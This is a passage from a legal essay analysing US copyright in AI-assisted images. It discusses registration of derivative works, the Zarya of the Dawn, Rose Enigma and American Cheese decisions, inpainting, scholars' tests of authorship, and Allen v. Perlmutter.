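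An unedited output can be an adaptation for the purposes of infringement without carrying any new copyright. If a stranger runs our artist's drawing through a model without permission, the artist has to show that the output is substantially similar to her drawing. In *Well-Made*, the Second Circuit used that test for both the right to copy and the right to adapt. The stranger's lack of creativity is no defence. But if he claims a copyright of his own in the output, he has to show original human authorship, and he has none.

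### What one certificate covers

An artist who has registered only one of her two pictures may need to sue over the other. Several courts have addressed this problem, but only for works in which people made both the older and the newer material.

The leading case, the Second Circuit's *Streetwise Maps, Inc. v. VanDam, Inc.* (1998), concerned street maps of New York. Streetwise had registered a later version of its Manhattan map, and the certificate listed subway and bus lines as the additions. Streetwise sued a competitor for using purple water and a white street grid, features from Streetwise's earlier, unregistered map. The competitor argued that the certificate covered only the subway and bus lines. The court disagreed, because Streetwise owned the copyright in both maps.

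The Fourth Circuit reached a similar result for two clip-art collections in *Xoom, Inc. v. Imageline, Inc.* (2003). Imageline had registered each collection as a whole, and the court let it sue over the individual images inside them. But the court expressly avoided deciding whether the images were themselves registered. The Ninth Circuit answered that question in Lippitt's case, holding that an owner who registers a derivative work also registers any elements of her earlier work that it includes.

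The difference can affect how much an owner recovers, because statutory damages and attorney's fees usually depend on registering before the infringement starts. If the certificate for an output also registers the drawn lines in it, the artist can seek those remedies against someone who copies the lines afterward. The Fourth Circuit seems to have allowed this, because it wrote that improper use of any copyrightable image in the collections could lead to statutory damages. That is hard to reconcile with leaving undecided whether those images were registered.

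The rule does not work in reverse. Well-Made Toy had registered a 20-inch rag doll. It later enlarged the patterns on a photocopier and adjusted the proportions by eye to make a 48-inch doll, which it never registered. A competitor copied large parts of the bigger doll. The Second Circuit held that the registration for the 20-inch doll did not allow Well-Made to sue over the 48-inch one. The competitor had not infringed the smaller doll either, because the only protectable similarity was in the shapes, which Well-Made had changed when it enlarged the doll.

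These cases don't quite fit an unedited output, because it has no new human layer to register. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning still works, since it relied on the rule that registration covers all the copyrightable material in the deposit. A drawn contour in the portrait is copyrightable material, even if AI shaded the skin beside it. The *Suryast* Board took a stricter view and told Sahni to deposit the photograph itself. That makes sense if he wants to register the whole photograph, but not if he claims only the part visible in the output.

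Either deposit alone therefore leaves some of our artist's work unregistered. If she deposits only the portrait, she does not register details of the drawing that the model removed, such as fine cross-hatching on the neck. If she deposits only the drawing, she can sue over its lines when someone copies them from the portrait, but she cannot use the certificate to claim any new arrangement in the portrait or the eyes she repainted.

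### Duration, damages and transfers

The three explanations make no difference to how long our artist's copyright lasts. She made both the drawing and any new contribution, so any copyright she owns in either expires seventy years after her death.

Whether the output has a new copyright can matter to a company because it can affect how long protection lasts. Copyright in a work made for hire lasts 95 years from publication or 120 years from creation, whichever ends sooner. Suppose a company published a staff illustrator's drawing in 2000, soon after he made it. In 2026, another employee runs the drawing through a model, and the company publishes the output that year without edits. If only the drawing's copyright protects the output, protection ends in 2095. If the employee combined the material creatively enough to earn a new copyright, that copyright could last until 2121, but it would cover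 only the combination. Treating the drawing and the output as one continuing work should not extend the drawing's protection, because its term has been running since it was published in 2000.

Statutory damages depend on the number of works infringed, usually $750 to $30,000 for each work and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. All the parts of a compilation or derivative work count as one work. Imageline's collections held 1,580 and 9,618 images, but the Fourth Circuit counted works rather than registration certificates and allowed it at most two awards, one for each collection.

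If someone sells prints of our artist's portrait, she can therefore expect one award, even though the portrait also contains her drawing. If the seller also sells prints of the drawing, she may ask for two awards, but she has a chance of getting them only if she has a separate copyright in the portrait. Otherwise, the seller has infringed only the copyright in the drawing, in two forms. Even if she has a separate copyright, the seller could argue that the drawing is part of a single derivative work.

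Selling the drawing's copyright could cause her the most trouble. Suppose she signs a contract transferring "all copyright in the ink drawing" to a greeting card company and forgets to mention the portrait. If the drawing's copyright is the only one in the unedited output, the company controls the lines she drew in it, and she needs permission to sell prints of it. If she has a new copyright in the combination, she could stop the company from using the combination, but she would still need its permission to use the drawing, as the owners of *Rear Window* needed permission to use Woolrich's story. If the two pictures are one continuing work, the parties may argue about whether she sold all of it or only an early stage.

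She would also lose the benefit of *Streetwise*, because a certificate for the portrait supports a claim over the drawing only while the same person owns both. A sentence in the contract about existing and future outputs would avoid most of these problems.

### How a court filters out the model's part

In an infringement case, the owner must first prove that the defendant actually copied her picture, often by showing access and similarity. At this stage the Second Circuit considers the whole of each work, including parts that copyright does not protect, so details the model added can help prove copying. If the defendant's picture has the same accidental highlight on the left cheek, he very likely copied the output, even though nobody owns the highlight.

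The owner then has to show that the defendant took enough protected expression, so the court sets the unprotected parts aside. In *Streetwise*, these included the locations of streets, water and landmarks, which left the way the company had chosen and combined its colours and symbols. Both maps had purple water and white streets, but an atlas had shown the oceans in purple as early as 1943. The maps' other colours were quite different, with yellow and aqua on Streetwise's and peach, lavender, blue and green on its competitor's. The court found no infringement.

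For an AI picture, the court would also remove whatever the model determined. Kaiser, Song and Frankel (2025), in *Reconciling Copyright Originality for Photography and Generative Artificial Intelligence*, propose using this dissection earlier, when deciding whether an AI-assisted image is original. They argue that a court need not treat every human choice as creative, just as it does not treat every element of a picture as creative. They also suggest thin copyright as a model. Under their approach, a court would separate our artist's contour from her request for soft light, rather than treat her as the author of everything or nothing.

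Guan also objects to judging a picture by who had ultimate control of it. Guan argues that this test worked tolerably well when tools were transparent and predictable, but goes wrong when people work back and forth with systems that involve chance.

One objection to dissection is that a court can cut almost any picture into pieces too simple to protect, such as a single line or a patch of brown. The *Streetwise* court avoided this problem by comparing how each company had combined its elements, rather than comparing each colour on its own. It also asked whether the two maps had a similar overall "concept" and "feel".

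That last step is risky for an AI picture. Much of the feel of *Rose Enigma* comes from its glossy realism, which Kashtanova disclaimed. A judge who relied on general impression could easily credit Kashtanova with the model's work, or find no infringement in a plain line drawing that copied every leaf. It would be safer to remove the machine-made material first and then compare how the remaining human elements fit together.

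Registration examiners would need to compare the starting image with the output, and perhaps read an account of how the applicant had used the model. The Copyright Office did this for *Rose Enigma*, but a practical objection is that it cannot do so for every application. It could instead register the human expression in general terms and leave the detailed comparison to the few cases that reach a court.

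### Three copiers of *Rose Enigma*

Suppose three businesses use *Rose Enigma* without permission. A poster company prints the whole image. A jewellery maker engraves a flat line design that copies only the outline of the mask and the placement of the four leaves. A game studio applies the image's lighting and realistic modelling of the skin to its own drawing of an old man.

| Copier | Does it infringe the copyright in the drawing? | Does it infringe any copyright in the combination? |
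|---|---|---|
| Poster company | Yes | Yes, if that copyright exists |
| Jewellery maker | Probably, if the outline and placement are close | No, because it took no machine-made material |
| Game studio | No, unless it also took Kashtanova's contours or placement | Probably not |

Treating the drawing and the output as one continuing work would lead to the same results as relying on the drawing's copyright alone, because the machine-made parts would still be unprotected.

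The poster company has the weakest position. It copied the outline, stems, rosebuds and leaves, and the unprotected lighting in the same image does not excuse that. It may have a better argument about how much it owes. An infringer can keep the profits it proves came from something other than the copyrighted work, so the company could try to show that people bought the poster for its realism. That would be hard to prove, because buyers see the face and the lighting together.

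The jewellery maker's design looks much less like *Rose Enigma*, but it takes material that Kashtanova drew. Whether it takes enough is harder to decide. Paul, Weiss (2003), a law firm, describes copies that resemble a work without literally reproducing any significant part of it as one of copyright's most difficult problems. A mask with four leaves is only an idea, and an ordinary oval outline would count for little. Kashtanova's case would be stronger if the engraving followed the particular curve of the mask and put all four leaves in the same unusual positions. Kashtanova invented those leaves, so there is no need to treat the drawing's copyright as thin.

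This example also shows why a copyright in the combination cannot be the only explanation for the registration. The jeweller copied the outline and the leaves, which the Office found perceptible in the output, but left out everything the model made. There is therefore no combination of human and machine material to infringe.

The game studio is free to copy the lighting, however obvious the copying is. Copying the modelling is riskier, because shading can reproduce the shapes in the drawing underneath. If the studio cuts out one realistic lip and puts it on another face, it probably takes nothing of Kashtanova's. If it keeps the whole shaded face and erases only the edge of the mask, the nose, mouth and cheekbones are still where Kashtanova placed them in relation to one another, so the studio would have copied part of the drawing without copying any of its pen lines.

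## Can editing the output create new copyright?

A person who changes a model's output can own what she adds if she made the addition herself and it is creative enough. Editing can therefore create a new copyright, which supplying a starting image usually does not do. But people use the word "editing" for three different activities. Our artist can repaint the glassy eyes by hand. She can generate fifteen portraits and combine the hair from one with the window from another. Or she can mark the area around the eyes and tell the model to generate better eyes.

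Under the Copyright Office's current approach, these support different claims:

| Kind of edit | What the person determines | What her copyright can cover |
|---|---|---|
| Repainting by hand | Shapes, colours and brushstrokes | The new painting itself |
| Combining generated parts | Which parts appear, and where | The selection and arrangement, but none of the parts |
| Regenerating a marked region | Where the change goes, and in general terms what it shows | At most the selection and arrangement of regions, and probably only after several rounds |

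You can't tell which kind of edit someone made from the name of the software alone. Photoshop has both ordinary brushes and a "generative fill" command that uses a model to regenerate a selected region, so "edited in Photoshop" could describe any row of the table.

### Adding human work to a generated picture

In its January 2025 report, the U.S. Copyright Office confirmed that a person's changes to AI-generated material can be substantial enough to meet the standard for copyright. The copyright covers only those changes, and the generated picture beneath them stays unprotected. The Kernochan Center had urged the Office to assess such changes as it would changes to any earlier work, and the Office agreed that derivative works are a helpful analogy. The requirements from *Batlin* and *Schrock* therefore apply here too. The change must be more than trivial, and people must be able to distinguish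 it from the generated picture.

If an illustrator generates an image of an empty harbour from a prompt and then paints three fishing boats on the water, she owns the copyright in the boats as she painted them. Anyone may copy the harbour, even from her version, as long as they leave out the boats.

The U.S. Copyright Office does not technically count her picture as a derivative work, although it looks like one, because the generated picture beneath the boats is not a work of authorship. Legally, the generated harbour is much like a real one, in that an artist can base her own picture on it without adapting an earlier author's work.

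This makes little difference to the boats, which qualify as original work under the usual rules. It also doesn't let the illustrator avoid a disclaimer. One clause of section 409 requires applicants to identify any preexisting work that a derivative work is based on, and she could argue that she has none to identify. But the next clause lets the Register ask for any other information that bears on the existence or ownership of the copyright. In the Allen lawsuit, the U.S. Copyright Office relies on that clause for its power to ask about material that no human made.

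The distinction matters more when the base contains a human drawing. Our artist's ink drawing is a work of authorship, so the portrait she based on it, with its repainted eyes, meets the statutory definition of a derivative work. Her copyright in the eyes is no stronger than it would be on a wholly generated face. But if a poster company copies the portrait and replaces the eyes with its own, it has still taken the contours she drew, and she can sue over those. If she had started with a text prompt and painted only the eyes, the company would have copied none of her work.

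She loses this advantage if the model changed the drawing so much that the two pictures are no longer substantially similar. She would then have to rely on the eyes alone, like the illustrator with her boats.

### The edits in *Zarya of the Dawn*

The Office considered both hand edits and arrangement in *Zarya of the Dawn*, Kashtanova's comic book. It had registered the whole comic before learning that Midjourney had generated the images, from what Kashtanova described as "hundreds or thousands of descriptive prompts". In a letter of 21 February 2023, it cancelled that registration and issued a narrower one.

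Kashtanova kept the copyright in the text and in the arrangement of words and pictures, according to Nixon Peabody's *US Copyright Office limits registration for AI-created Zarya of the Dawn* (2023). A publisher that reprints a whole page without permission therefore infringes that copyright, but a company that prints one unedited panel on a T-shirt, without the text, probably does not.

Kashtanova also claimed copyright in individual images on the basis of their own edits. In one picture of Zarya, the main character, Kashtanova had changed the lips and mouth. According to Manatt's *A New Dawn for Copyright*, the Office found these changes too minor and imperceptible to supply the creativity that copyright requires. Elsewhere Kashtanova had used Photoshop for "aging of the face" (quoted in Mondaq's *US Copyright Office Partially Allows Registration of Work Having AI-Generated Images*), smoothing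 gradients, and changing lines and shapes. According to its brief in the Allen case, the Office wrote that such edits to individual images "could provide human authorship" and that the new certificate would not exclude them.

So the certificate may cover some of the Photoshop work, but it doesn't identify which lines on the aged face are Kashtanova's. If someone copied only that face, a court would have to work out what Midjourney generated and what Kashtanova added.

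The decision about the lips is a warning for our artist, since a pair of eyes takes up about as much of a portrait as a mouth does. But the Office objected that the changes were hard to see, and editing a larger area would not have fixed that. Ageing a face can mean deciding where each wrinkle runs and how far the skin sags, with visible results. Our artist's edits should qualify for protection if she painted visibly different irises, lids and highlights. The threshold does not seem to be high. A few months before the *Zarya* letter, an examiner found new creative authorship in Jason Allen's Photoshop edits, some of which he had described as fixing cosmetic flaws.

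The U.S. Copyright Office calls human text with AI images a "relatively common scenario" in applications and says it has made several similar registrations since Kashtanova's. A single picture is harder to protect as an arrangement because it has no pages or panels to arrange.

### Midjourney's meadow

The 2025 report also deals with tools that regenerate part of a picture. Its example comes from Midjourney's own instructions for new users:

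1. The user enters the prompt "meadow trail lithograph", and the model returns several candidate images.
2. The user chooses one and enlarges it.
3. With a freehand tool, the user marks a region of the picture.
4. The user changes the prompt to "meadow stream lithograph", and the model returns candidates in which only that region is new.
5. The user again chooses one and enlarges it.

Midjourney then repeats the process to change the picture further. The U.S. Copyright Office concluded that such editing tools, unlike prompts alone, can let the user "control the selection and placement of individual creative elements". If the changes are original enough, which depends on the case, the Office said "the output should be copyrightable".

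The Office did not say whether the meadow itself would qualify. It probably would not after a single round, since the user has put one stream into one landscape, and the Office generally considers a combination of only two or three elements too slight. Later rounds would strengthen the claim by adding more elements and more decisions about how they relate.

The phrase "the output should be copyrightable" is also broader than the rest of the report. A few pages earlier, the Office wrote that copyright in a creative arrangement covers the output as a whole but not the AI-generated material alone. Together, the two passages mean that the user could stop someone from copying the meadow with its trail, stream and other additions in their places, but not from cutting out the stream and using it in another picture.

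### *A Single Piece of American Cheese*

The Office had already received an application that tested this rule. Kent Keirsey, chief executive of the AI image company Invoke, had made a picture of a woman's face in fractured glass with a slice of cheese melting on her head. He wanted to find out how little human involvement the Office would accept.

Keirsey began with a text prompt that asked for "fractured glass, faces in the facets", brushstrokes and spaghetti noodle hair, according to the Patry Copyright Blog's *Cheese and AI* (2025). A version of Stable Diffusion returned three images. He chose one, put it on a digital canvas and extended it. He then used inpainting, which regenerates a masked area, more than 35 times in about ten minutes. Some rounds refined existing parts of the image, and others added a third eye, the cheese, an upper body and internal organs. The model generated every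 visible part of the finished picture.

The Office refused to register the picture in August 2024, saying it lacked the necessary human authorship. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *AI-generated image received copyright registration based on "selection, coordination, and arrangement"* (2025) reports that Invoke asked again and sent more evidence, including a time-lapse video of Keirsey at work and an explanation of what he had done. The Office registered the picture on 30 January 2025. In its letter, the Office found enough human authorship in the "selection, arrangement, and coordination of the AI-generated material". Invoke is the legal author because Keirsey made the picture as its employee.

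Invoke (2025) accurately announced that it had secured copyright in an image "composed entirely" of AI-generated material, but by its own account it claimed only the selection, coordination and arrangement of the inpainted parts, not the parts themselves. Anyone may therefore copy a single part, such as the slice of cheese. But someone who paints their own version with the third eye, noodles, cheese and organs all in the same places may infringe, even if each element looks different.

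*American Cheese* fits the law of compilations better than *Rose Enigma* does. A compiler has to collect material that already exists, and each patch existed as a candidate before Keirsey accepted it. He also had far more than two or three elements. *U.S. Copyright Office Grants Registration to AI-Generated Artwork* (2025), an article from Harvard, interprets the registration as applying the principle from *Zarya* that AI-generated pictures cannot be registered but a person's arrangement of them can. But the panels of a comic stay separate on the page, while an inpainting model blends each new patch into its surroundings by matching colours and continuing lines, so some of the coordination in *American Cheese* is the model's work.

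IPWatchdog's *The U.S. Copyright Office, GenAI, and the Advancement of Culture* (2025) connects the registration to the Supreme Court's definition of an author as the person who translates an idea into fixed, tangible expression. Keirsey did that with the layout but not with the shine on the cheese, and the registration does not depend on his having created the shine.

William Patry thought the changes were slight and concluded that Invoke had persuaded the Office by showing the creative choices behind them. Invoke submitted the same picture both times and changed only the evidence, which supports his conclusion. The ten minutes should not count against the company, since the amount of effort is irrelevant under *Feist*.

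Invoke, which was also advertising its software, called the picture a test of where the "floor" for protection lies and told artists who make hundreds of decisions that they could now feel confident. One successful application shows that 35 documented rounds were enough for one examiner. It does not show whether ten would have been, and no court has to follow it. The D.C. Circuit had no human changes to consider in *Thaler* because, as Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Denies Review in AI Authorship Case* points out, Thaler had not edited his picture. The Review Board's best-known decision on an edited output is still its 2023 refusal to register Allen's picture, which it based on the missing disclaimer.

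### Is inpainting just more prompting?

The Office says that someone who revises a prompt and runs it again is only "re-rolling" the dice. She is still accepting the system's interpretation of her request, no matter how many times she does it. But someone who inpaints also writes a prompt, looks at what the model returns and accepts or rejects it. It is reasonable to ask why 35 prompts for parts of a picture can support a registration when 600 prompts for a whole picture cannot.

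ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog by the law professor Edward Lee, calls the Office's distinction false for this reason. Lee wants more protection and argues that the only question should be whether a person made a minimally creative selection or arrangement, by whatever means. But a sceptic could accept the same comparison and conclude that neither activity deserves copyright.

The best reply is that a mask fixes the position of the change. If Keirsey only types "a slice of cheese on her head", the model may put it over her ear, make it enormous or leave it out. If he masks the top of her head, the software can change only that area, so the cheese can't go anywhere else. In that respect he resembles the plaintiff in *Andrien v. Southern Ocean County Chamber of Commerce*, a 1991 Third Circuit case that the U.S. Copyright Office cites against Allen. Andrien had assembled a series of maps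 and told a printing firm in detail how to combine them into one. The court held that he could be the author because the printer carried out his directions without changing the substance.

The comparison works only for placement, because the software puts the cheese where Keirsey told it to but does not transcribe a cheese he had already designed. The registration therefore covers only the arrangement, the one thing Keirsey himself decided, which is consistent with the Office's view of prompts.

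One reader of Lee's blog found it absurd that the placement of the cheese counts as human artistry but the cheese itself does not, when almost any other way of depicting it, from carving to digital ink, would have qualified. The result is odd, but compilations often work this way. The editor of an anthology of public-domain poems owns the copyright in the order of the poems, but not in the poems themselves.

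Selection is the weaker part of Invoke's claim. The Office does not regard picking one output from several as a creative act. Doctorow (2026), in *Formalities*, is more generous and thinks that choosing a favourite from many images can earn a "tiny" amount of copyright. If one pick is not creative, it is hard to see why 35 separate picks should be. Keirsey's choices were different because they depended on one another. Once the face had a third eye, he had to decide what else would go with it and where. Picking one output for each of 35 unrelated pictures would not involve such decisions.

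A mask may sometimes contain the user's own expression. If she draws it in the precise outline of a heron and the model fills it to the edge, the outline is hers, much like the contours in our artist's drawing. But most masks are loose ovals around the thing to be changed, and the model determines the shape inside.

The distinction will be harder to maintain with instruction-based editors, which let a user change one bird in a flock by describing its position. She has selected a particular element, just as she could with a mask. The Office's reasoning should cover her if the editor reliably changes only that bird, because the reasoning depends on whether she controls the selection and placement. But these editors regenerate the whole picture, so she would need to show that the other birds stayed where they were.

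### Proving each edit

The application to register *American Cheese* failed and then succeeded without any change to the picture, so viewers can't tell what is protected by looking at it. Doctorow describes this as an administrative problem, because other people need to know which parts of a work they may copy, and the author needs to prove which parts are hers. His example is an animation in which a person draws a character and AI supplies its movements. Anyone may use those movements for a different character, but they first need a way to find out that AI made them.

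In the Allen case, the U.S. Copyright Office stressed that an applicant need only give a brief statement on the application form, not a detailed list of tools or the exact proportion of the work that each produced. Fuller records matter if an examiner asks questions, as one did when Allen applied, or if a defendant later disputes the registration.

Reed Smith's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari in Thaler v. Perlmutter* advises creators to keep their prompts, iterations, curation decisions and edits. These do not all prove the same thing, so it helps to match the records to the claim:

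- **Repainting by hand.** Our artist should save the untouched output, the finished portrait and a layered file with the new eyes on a layer of their own. The layer shows exactly which marks are new. It does not show whether a brush or generative fill made them, so a screen recording is useful as well.
- **Combining generated parts.** She should keep every source image, including the ones she rejected, and the layered file that shows where each piece went. The rejected images are evidence that she had real alternatives.
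- **Regenerating regions.** For each round, she should keep the mask, the prompt, the candidates and the version she accepted, in order. The masks are the most valuable, because they prove placement. A long list of prompts proves mainly that she asked for things.

Invoke's software collects most of the last group automatically. According to the Patry Copyright Blog, its Provenance Records feature stores each accepted region as a separate layer and logs the models, reference images and settings. Patry doubts that many artists will have such tools, or the lawyers Invoke had throughout. An artist with an ordinary image editor can reproduce much of the record by saving a numbered copy after every change, but she has to start before she knows whether the picture will be worth registering.

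Good records can also be used against an applicant who claims too much. In *Oliver v. Meow Wolf* (2023), a federal court in New Mexico invalidated a registration because the claimant had knowingly failed to exclude material that someone else had created. If our artist's files show that generative fill drew the irises and she painted only the highlights, she should claim the highlights alone, provided they amount to more than a few white dots.

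## How much control over the model makes its user an author?

So far our artist can claim only what she drew, painted or arranged, which excludes the window light that the model added to her portrait at her request. Two people are suing the Copyright Office because they believe that someone who directs a model also owns what it produces. Jason Allen wants to register all of *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, including the picture Midjourney returned. Ankit Sahni wants to register all of *Suryast*, including the swirling brushwork that an app applied to his photograph.

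In its January 2025 report, the U.S. Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone do not give a user enough control to make her the author of the output. It based that conclusion on "current generally available technology", so better tools could change the answer.

### Prompts as ideas

The U.S. Copyright Office reasons that a prompt describes what to depict, which is an idea, and that the model determines how the picture expresses it. The Office's example is a long prompt for a cat in glasses and a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. The output included the cat and the pipe but not the detailed wood described in the prompt. The prompt did not specify the cat's breed, pose or expression, so the model determined them. The model also added an unrequested human hand holding the newspaper.

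In its brief against Allen, the U.S. Copyright Office relies on similar examples from Midjourney. The prompt "celadon owl pitcher" produced twelve green owl-shaped pitchers with different outlines, shades of green and eye colours. A request for a happy white bunny with low ears produced several with high ears, one with an ear missing and one that looked unhappy. Midjourney's instructions say that a request for a party with "no cake" will probably produce a cake. Midjourney also advises users to write short, simple prompts and warns that the software will randomize whatever they leave out.

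These examples show that a few words do not determine what a pitcher looks like. They are weaker evidence about starting images, which can determine a good deal. Suppose our artist runs her ink drawing through the model twelve times with the same prompt and different seeds. If the tilt of the head stays the same while the highlight moves from cheek to forehead, she did not determine the highlight. But a feature that stays the same is not proof that she determined it. If all twelve faces have the same smooth skin, the model may give smooth skin to every portrait.

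Allen entered prompts into Midjourney at least 624 times. The U.S. Copyright Office answers that effort does not count toward authorship and that each new prompt only gave him more pictures to choose from. The Office says he could only accept a whole image or try again at each stage, because nothing in the record suggests that his first 623 prompts affected how Midjourney processed the 624th.

Allen also used Midjourney's "variations" command, which returns four new images similar in style and composition to one the user has picked. His choice therefore did influence the new images. But Midjourney had generated the composition they were based on, so the command gave him more influence over the result without making the earlier image his.

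The government's lawyers limited this argument to the software Allen used in 2022. They did not extend it to newer models, released from early 2025, that let people revise an image step by step in plain English. With those models, each instruction does build on the previous one, so a ruling against Allen might have little bearing on an artist who repeatedly corrects the same picture.

### Directing someone else's hand

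Courts have often decided whether a person who gave directions was an author of what somebody else made. In *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid* (1989), the Supreme Court described the author as generally the person who "actually creates the work". The U.S. Copyright Office cites this case and several about joint authorship to argue that even detailed instructions are not enough to make someone an author.

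In *S.O.S. v. Payday* (1989), a woman had told programmers what tasks her company's software should perform and how it should sort data. The Ninth Circuit held that she was not an author because she had done none of the coding. In *M.G.B. Homes v. Ameron Homes* (1990), a builder had given a contractor a thumbnail sketch of the floor plan he wanted and approved the finished drawings. Another federal appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit, held that he was not an author of the drawings.

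The builder's case is the closest to image-to-image generation, because he supplied a picture and someone else developed it. It suggests that a person who gives a model a rough layout does not become the author of the finished scene. Our artist has a stronger claim than he did, but only to what she drew. A thumbnail of a floor plan may convey little more than an idea, while her drawing contains a particular jaw and brow. She owns those features wherever they survive in the finished image, but the builder's case gives her no basis for claiming the lighting.

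*Andrien*, the case about the printed maps, is at the other end of the range. Under that case, whoever carries out the author's directions may do only "rote or mechanical transcription". A model that draws a cheek where the starting image shows only bare paper does much more than transcribe.

The comparison with human contractors has a weakness. When a court rules against a client, the programmer or draughtsman still owns the copyright, but if it rules against Allen, nobody owns copyright in the Midjourney image. Joint-authorship cases divide a copyright between people, and a judge might hesitate to use them to decide that no copyright exists. The Office can answer with *Kelley v. Chicago Park District* (2011), in which the Seventh Circuit held that a wildflower garden could not have copyright because it owed its form to nature. There is therefore already precedent for a person planning and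 tending something attractive without anyone having copyright in it.

### Cameras and dripped paint

In his main comparison, Allen told the court that using AI to make an image was like using a camera, as Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter* reports. The law treats photographers as authors even though they press a button and a machine forms the picture.

The U.S. Copyright Office agrees that an author may use a machine and need not make the work physically, but it disputes what follows from that. Sarony won his case over a photograph of Oscar Wilde because he had posed Wilde and arranged the costume and light. *Meshwerks*, a decision about digital car models that binds the Colorado court hearing Allen's case, confirms that a photograph has copyright to the extent that it reflects such choices. Allen cites a law review article claiming that Sarony's assistants staged the scene and worked the camera.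 The Office correctly calls this irrelevant because the Supreme Court did not consider it, though the claim does suggest that Sarony may have worked mainly by giving directions.

Allen also argues that photographers often benefit from luck, and cites *Harney v. Sony Pictures Television* (2013). The Office replies that the First Circuit, the appeals court in Boston, said the case did not involve a chance moment. The court also denied the photographer protection for much of what the camera recorded, including a father carrying his daughter piggyback, their clothes, and a church against a blue sky.

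Even if a judge accepts the camera comparison, it would give Allen less than he wants. Photographing a church doesn't give the photographer ownership of the church, and by the same logic, a user who chose the framing of an AI picture would own the framing but not everything inside it.

But the Office treats the photographer and Allen differently. A photographer can register a whole photograph without excluding the church in it, because the Office does not ask applicants to disclaim facts or ideas. Allen had to exclude the Midjourney image. The Office says nobody could tell from looking at his picture that a machine had made most of it, whereas anyone can see that the photographer did not build the church. That justifies asking for a disclosure, but it is a weaker reason for refusing registration when the applicant has already explained at length how he made the picture.

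Some people who commented on the U.S. Copyright Office's study compared AI users with Jackson Pollock, who dripped and flung paint without deciding where each drop would land, and with wildlife photographers who leave a camera running until an animal walks past. The Office answered that Pollock chose the colours, the number of layers, the texture and the placement of each addition, and carried out those choices with his own movements. It said the wildlife photographer chose the angle, location and exposure. In the Office's view, randomness does not rule out authorship if a person controls enough of the process.

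That answer is convincing for someone who only types a prompt. Pollock could see where one strand of paint had landed before he threw the next, while a prompter normally sees nothing useful until the model has finished the whole picture. The answer is less convincing for an artist who runs her drawing through the model at a low strength, paints over what she dislikes, and feeds the result back in twenty times. Like Pollock, she responds to each accident before causing another. She would have a good claim to the painting she did between runs, and a better claim to her composition as a whole than Allen has to his.

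### Liking what chance supplies

If our artist did not plan the highlight on the left cheek, perhaps she became its author when she decided to keep it. Lawyers call this authorship by adoption. Allen finds support for it in *Alfred Bell*, where Judge Frank wrote that an engraver could adopt an accidental variation as his own.

The U.S. Copyright Office notes that a later court described this passage as dictum, a remark the judge did not need for his decision. The Office also reads the passage more narrowly. The engraver in Frank's example slipped with his own hand, so the accidental mark was still his, whereas someone who approves a stranger's drawing has made no mark. Allen's lawyers nearly conceded the point when they acknowledged that selecting a shell on a beach may not make a person the owner "of that individual shell".

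In its 2025 report, the U.S. Copyright Office also rejected the argument that adopting an output makes the user its author. The Office thought that picking among outputs the user did not control was more like tending a living garden than splattering paint.

Jane Ginsburg and Luke Ali Budiardjo had objected to adoption on more theoretical grounds in *Authors and Machines* (2019). They argue that authorship has a mental step, in which the author forms a creative plan for the work, and a physical one, in which she carries out that plan herself or through people and tools under her control. The plan can leave room for accidents, as Pollock's did, but a person who comes across a finished thing and approves of it has neither planned it nor carried it out.

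Our artist satisfies both steps for the ink drawing. Her plan for the skin and light was only the words "photorealistic portrait, soft window light", which gave little detail, and the model worked out the rest. Ginsburg and Budiardjo accept that a machine's execution can count as its user's, because they regard even advanced machines as instruments of the people who design or use them. They also accept that some outputs have no author because neither the programmer nor the user contributed enough, and the light in her portrait probably falls into that group.

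The usual counterexample to the claim that choosing an image is adoption rather than authorship is a photographer who shoots three hundred frames at a wedding and publishes one. But she framed and exposed every frame, so she was already the author of the published one before she chose it. An artist who generates three hundred portraits from her own drawing has likewise authored the contours before she chooses a portrait, because she drew them, but she has not authored the light.

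### Three other tests

In joint comments to the Office in 2023, the law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Sprigman and Matthew Sag were more open to treating prompting as authorship. They accepted that a user could be an author if she gave the system detailed instructions and the output reflected the original expression in them. Much like the Office's rule on starting images, this test depends on whether the user's expression appears in the finished picture. A drawing will usually pass more easily than a prompt, since a drawn eyebrow contains far more detail than a sentence describing one.

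Daniel Gervais argues in *The Machine as Author* (2020) that the features that make a picture original deserve copyright if they result from human creative choices, and belong to the public domain if they result from the machine's. This test is easy to apply to the tilt of the head in the portrait, which the artist drew, and to the pores, which the model added. It is harder to apply to a feature with two causes, such as the shadow the model added under a cheekbone the artist drew. The cheekbone's position affected where the shadow fell, but the artist made no choice about the shadow, so Gervais would probably not grant her copyright in it.

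Edward Lee's position is the most favorable to users. In *Prompting Progress* (2024) and elsewhere, he objects that the Office demands a degree of control that copyright law has never required, and he would ask only whether the user contributed a minimum of creativity. He filed a brief supporting Allen on 3 September 2025, according to the Artificial Inventor Project's *Allen v Perlmutter*. Our artist's drawing, prompt and choice among versions would easily meet Lee's test. It is harder to work out what she would then own. *Feist* limits her copyright to what is original to her, which might not include the window light even if her prompt was creative enough to make her an author.

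The tests differ most when the instructions are specific. Suppose the user writes that the window is high on the left, a hard-edged shadow runs from the nose to the corner of the mouth, and the lower lip has two small highlights, and the model produces all three.

Samuelson and her colleagues might well credit the user with that arrangement of shadow and highlights. Gervais probably would too, since her choices caused it, though he would not credit her with the skin. Ginsburg and Budiardjo's answer would depend on whether she had planned enough and left little to the model. Lee would find the case simple. The Office would currently refuse, reasoning that a prompt does not control what the model does with it, even if this model happened to produce what she asked for.

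The Office's answer depends on models following instructions unreliably, which is a weak basis now that editing models follow specific instructions much better than Midjourney did in 2022. If the shadow lands where she asked for it every time, it is hard to argue that she has no control over its position. The test that Samuelson and her colleagues proposed seems the most workable of the four, because a court could compare the instructions with the picture one feature at a time.

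Even so, it would not give her much. Thousands of different shadows could run from a nose to the corner of a mouth, and her sentence does not specify which one. Her copyright could be no more specific than her words, so it may cover only an idea. She would have a stronger claim to the shadow if she drew it herself.

### *Allen v. Perlmutter*

Allen applied to register his picture on 21 September 2022, naming himself as sole author and not mentioning AI. The picture had won an art competition at a state fair, and the Office learned from the publicity that he had used Midjourney. When an examiner asked for his prompts, he declined. He later said that disclosing them could be like "explaining a magic trick", which seems far less impressive once people know how it works. Instead, he said in general terms that the prompts covered matters such as the subject, tone, composition, use of colour, and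 style or era.

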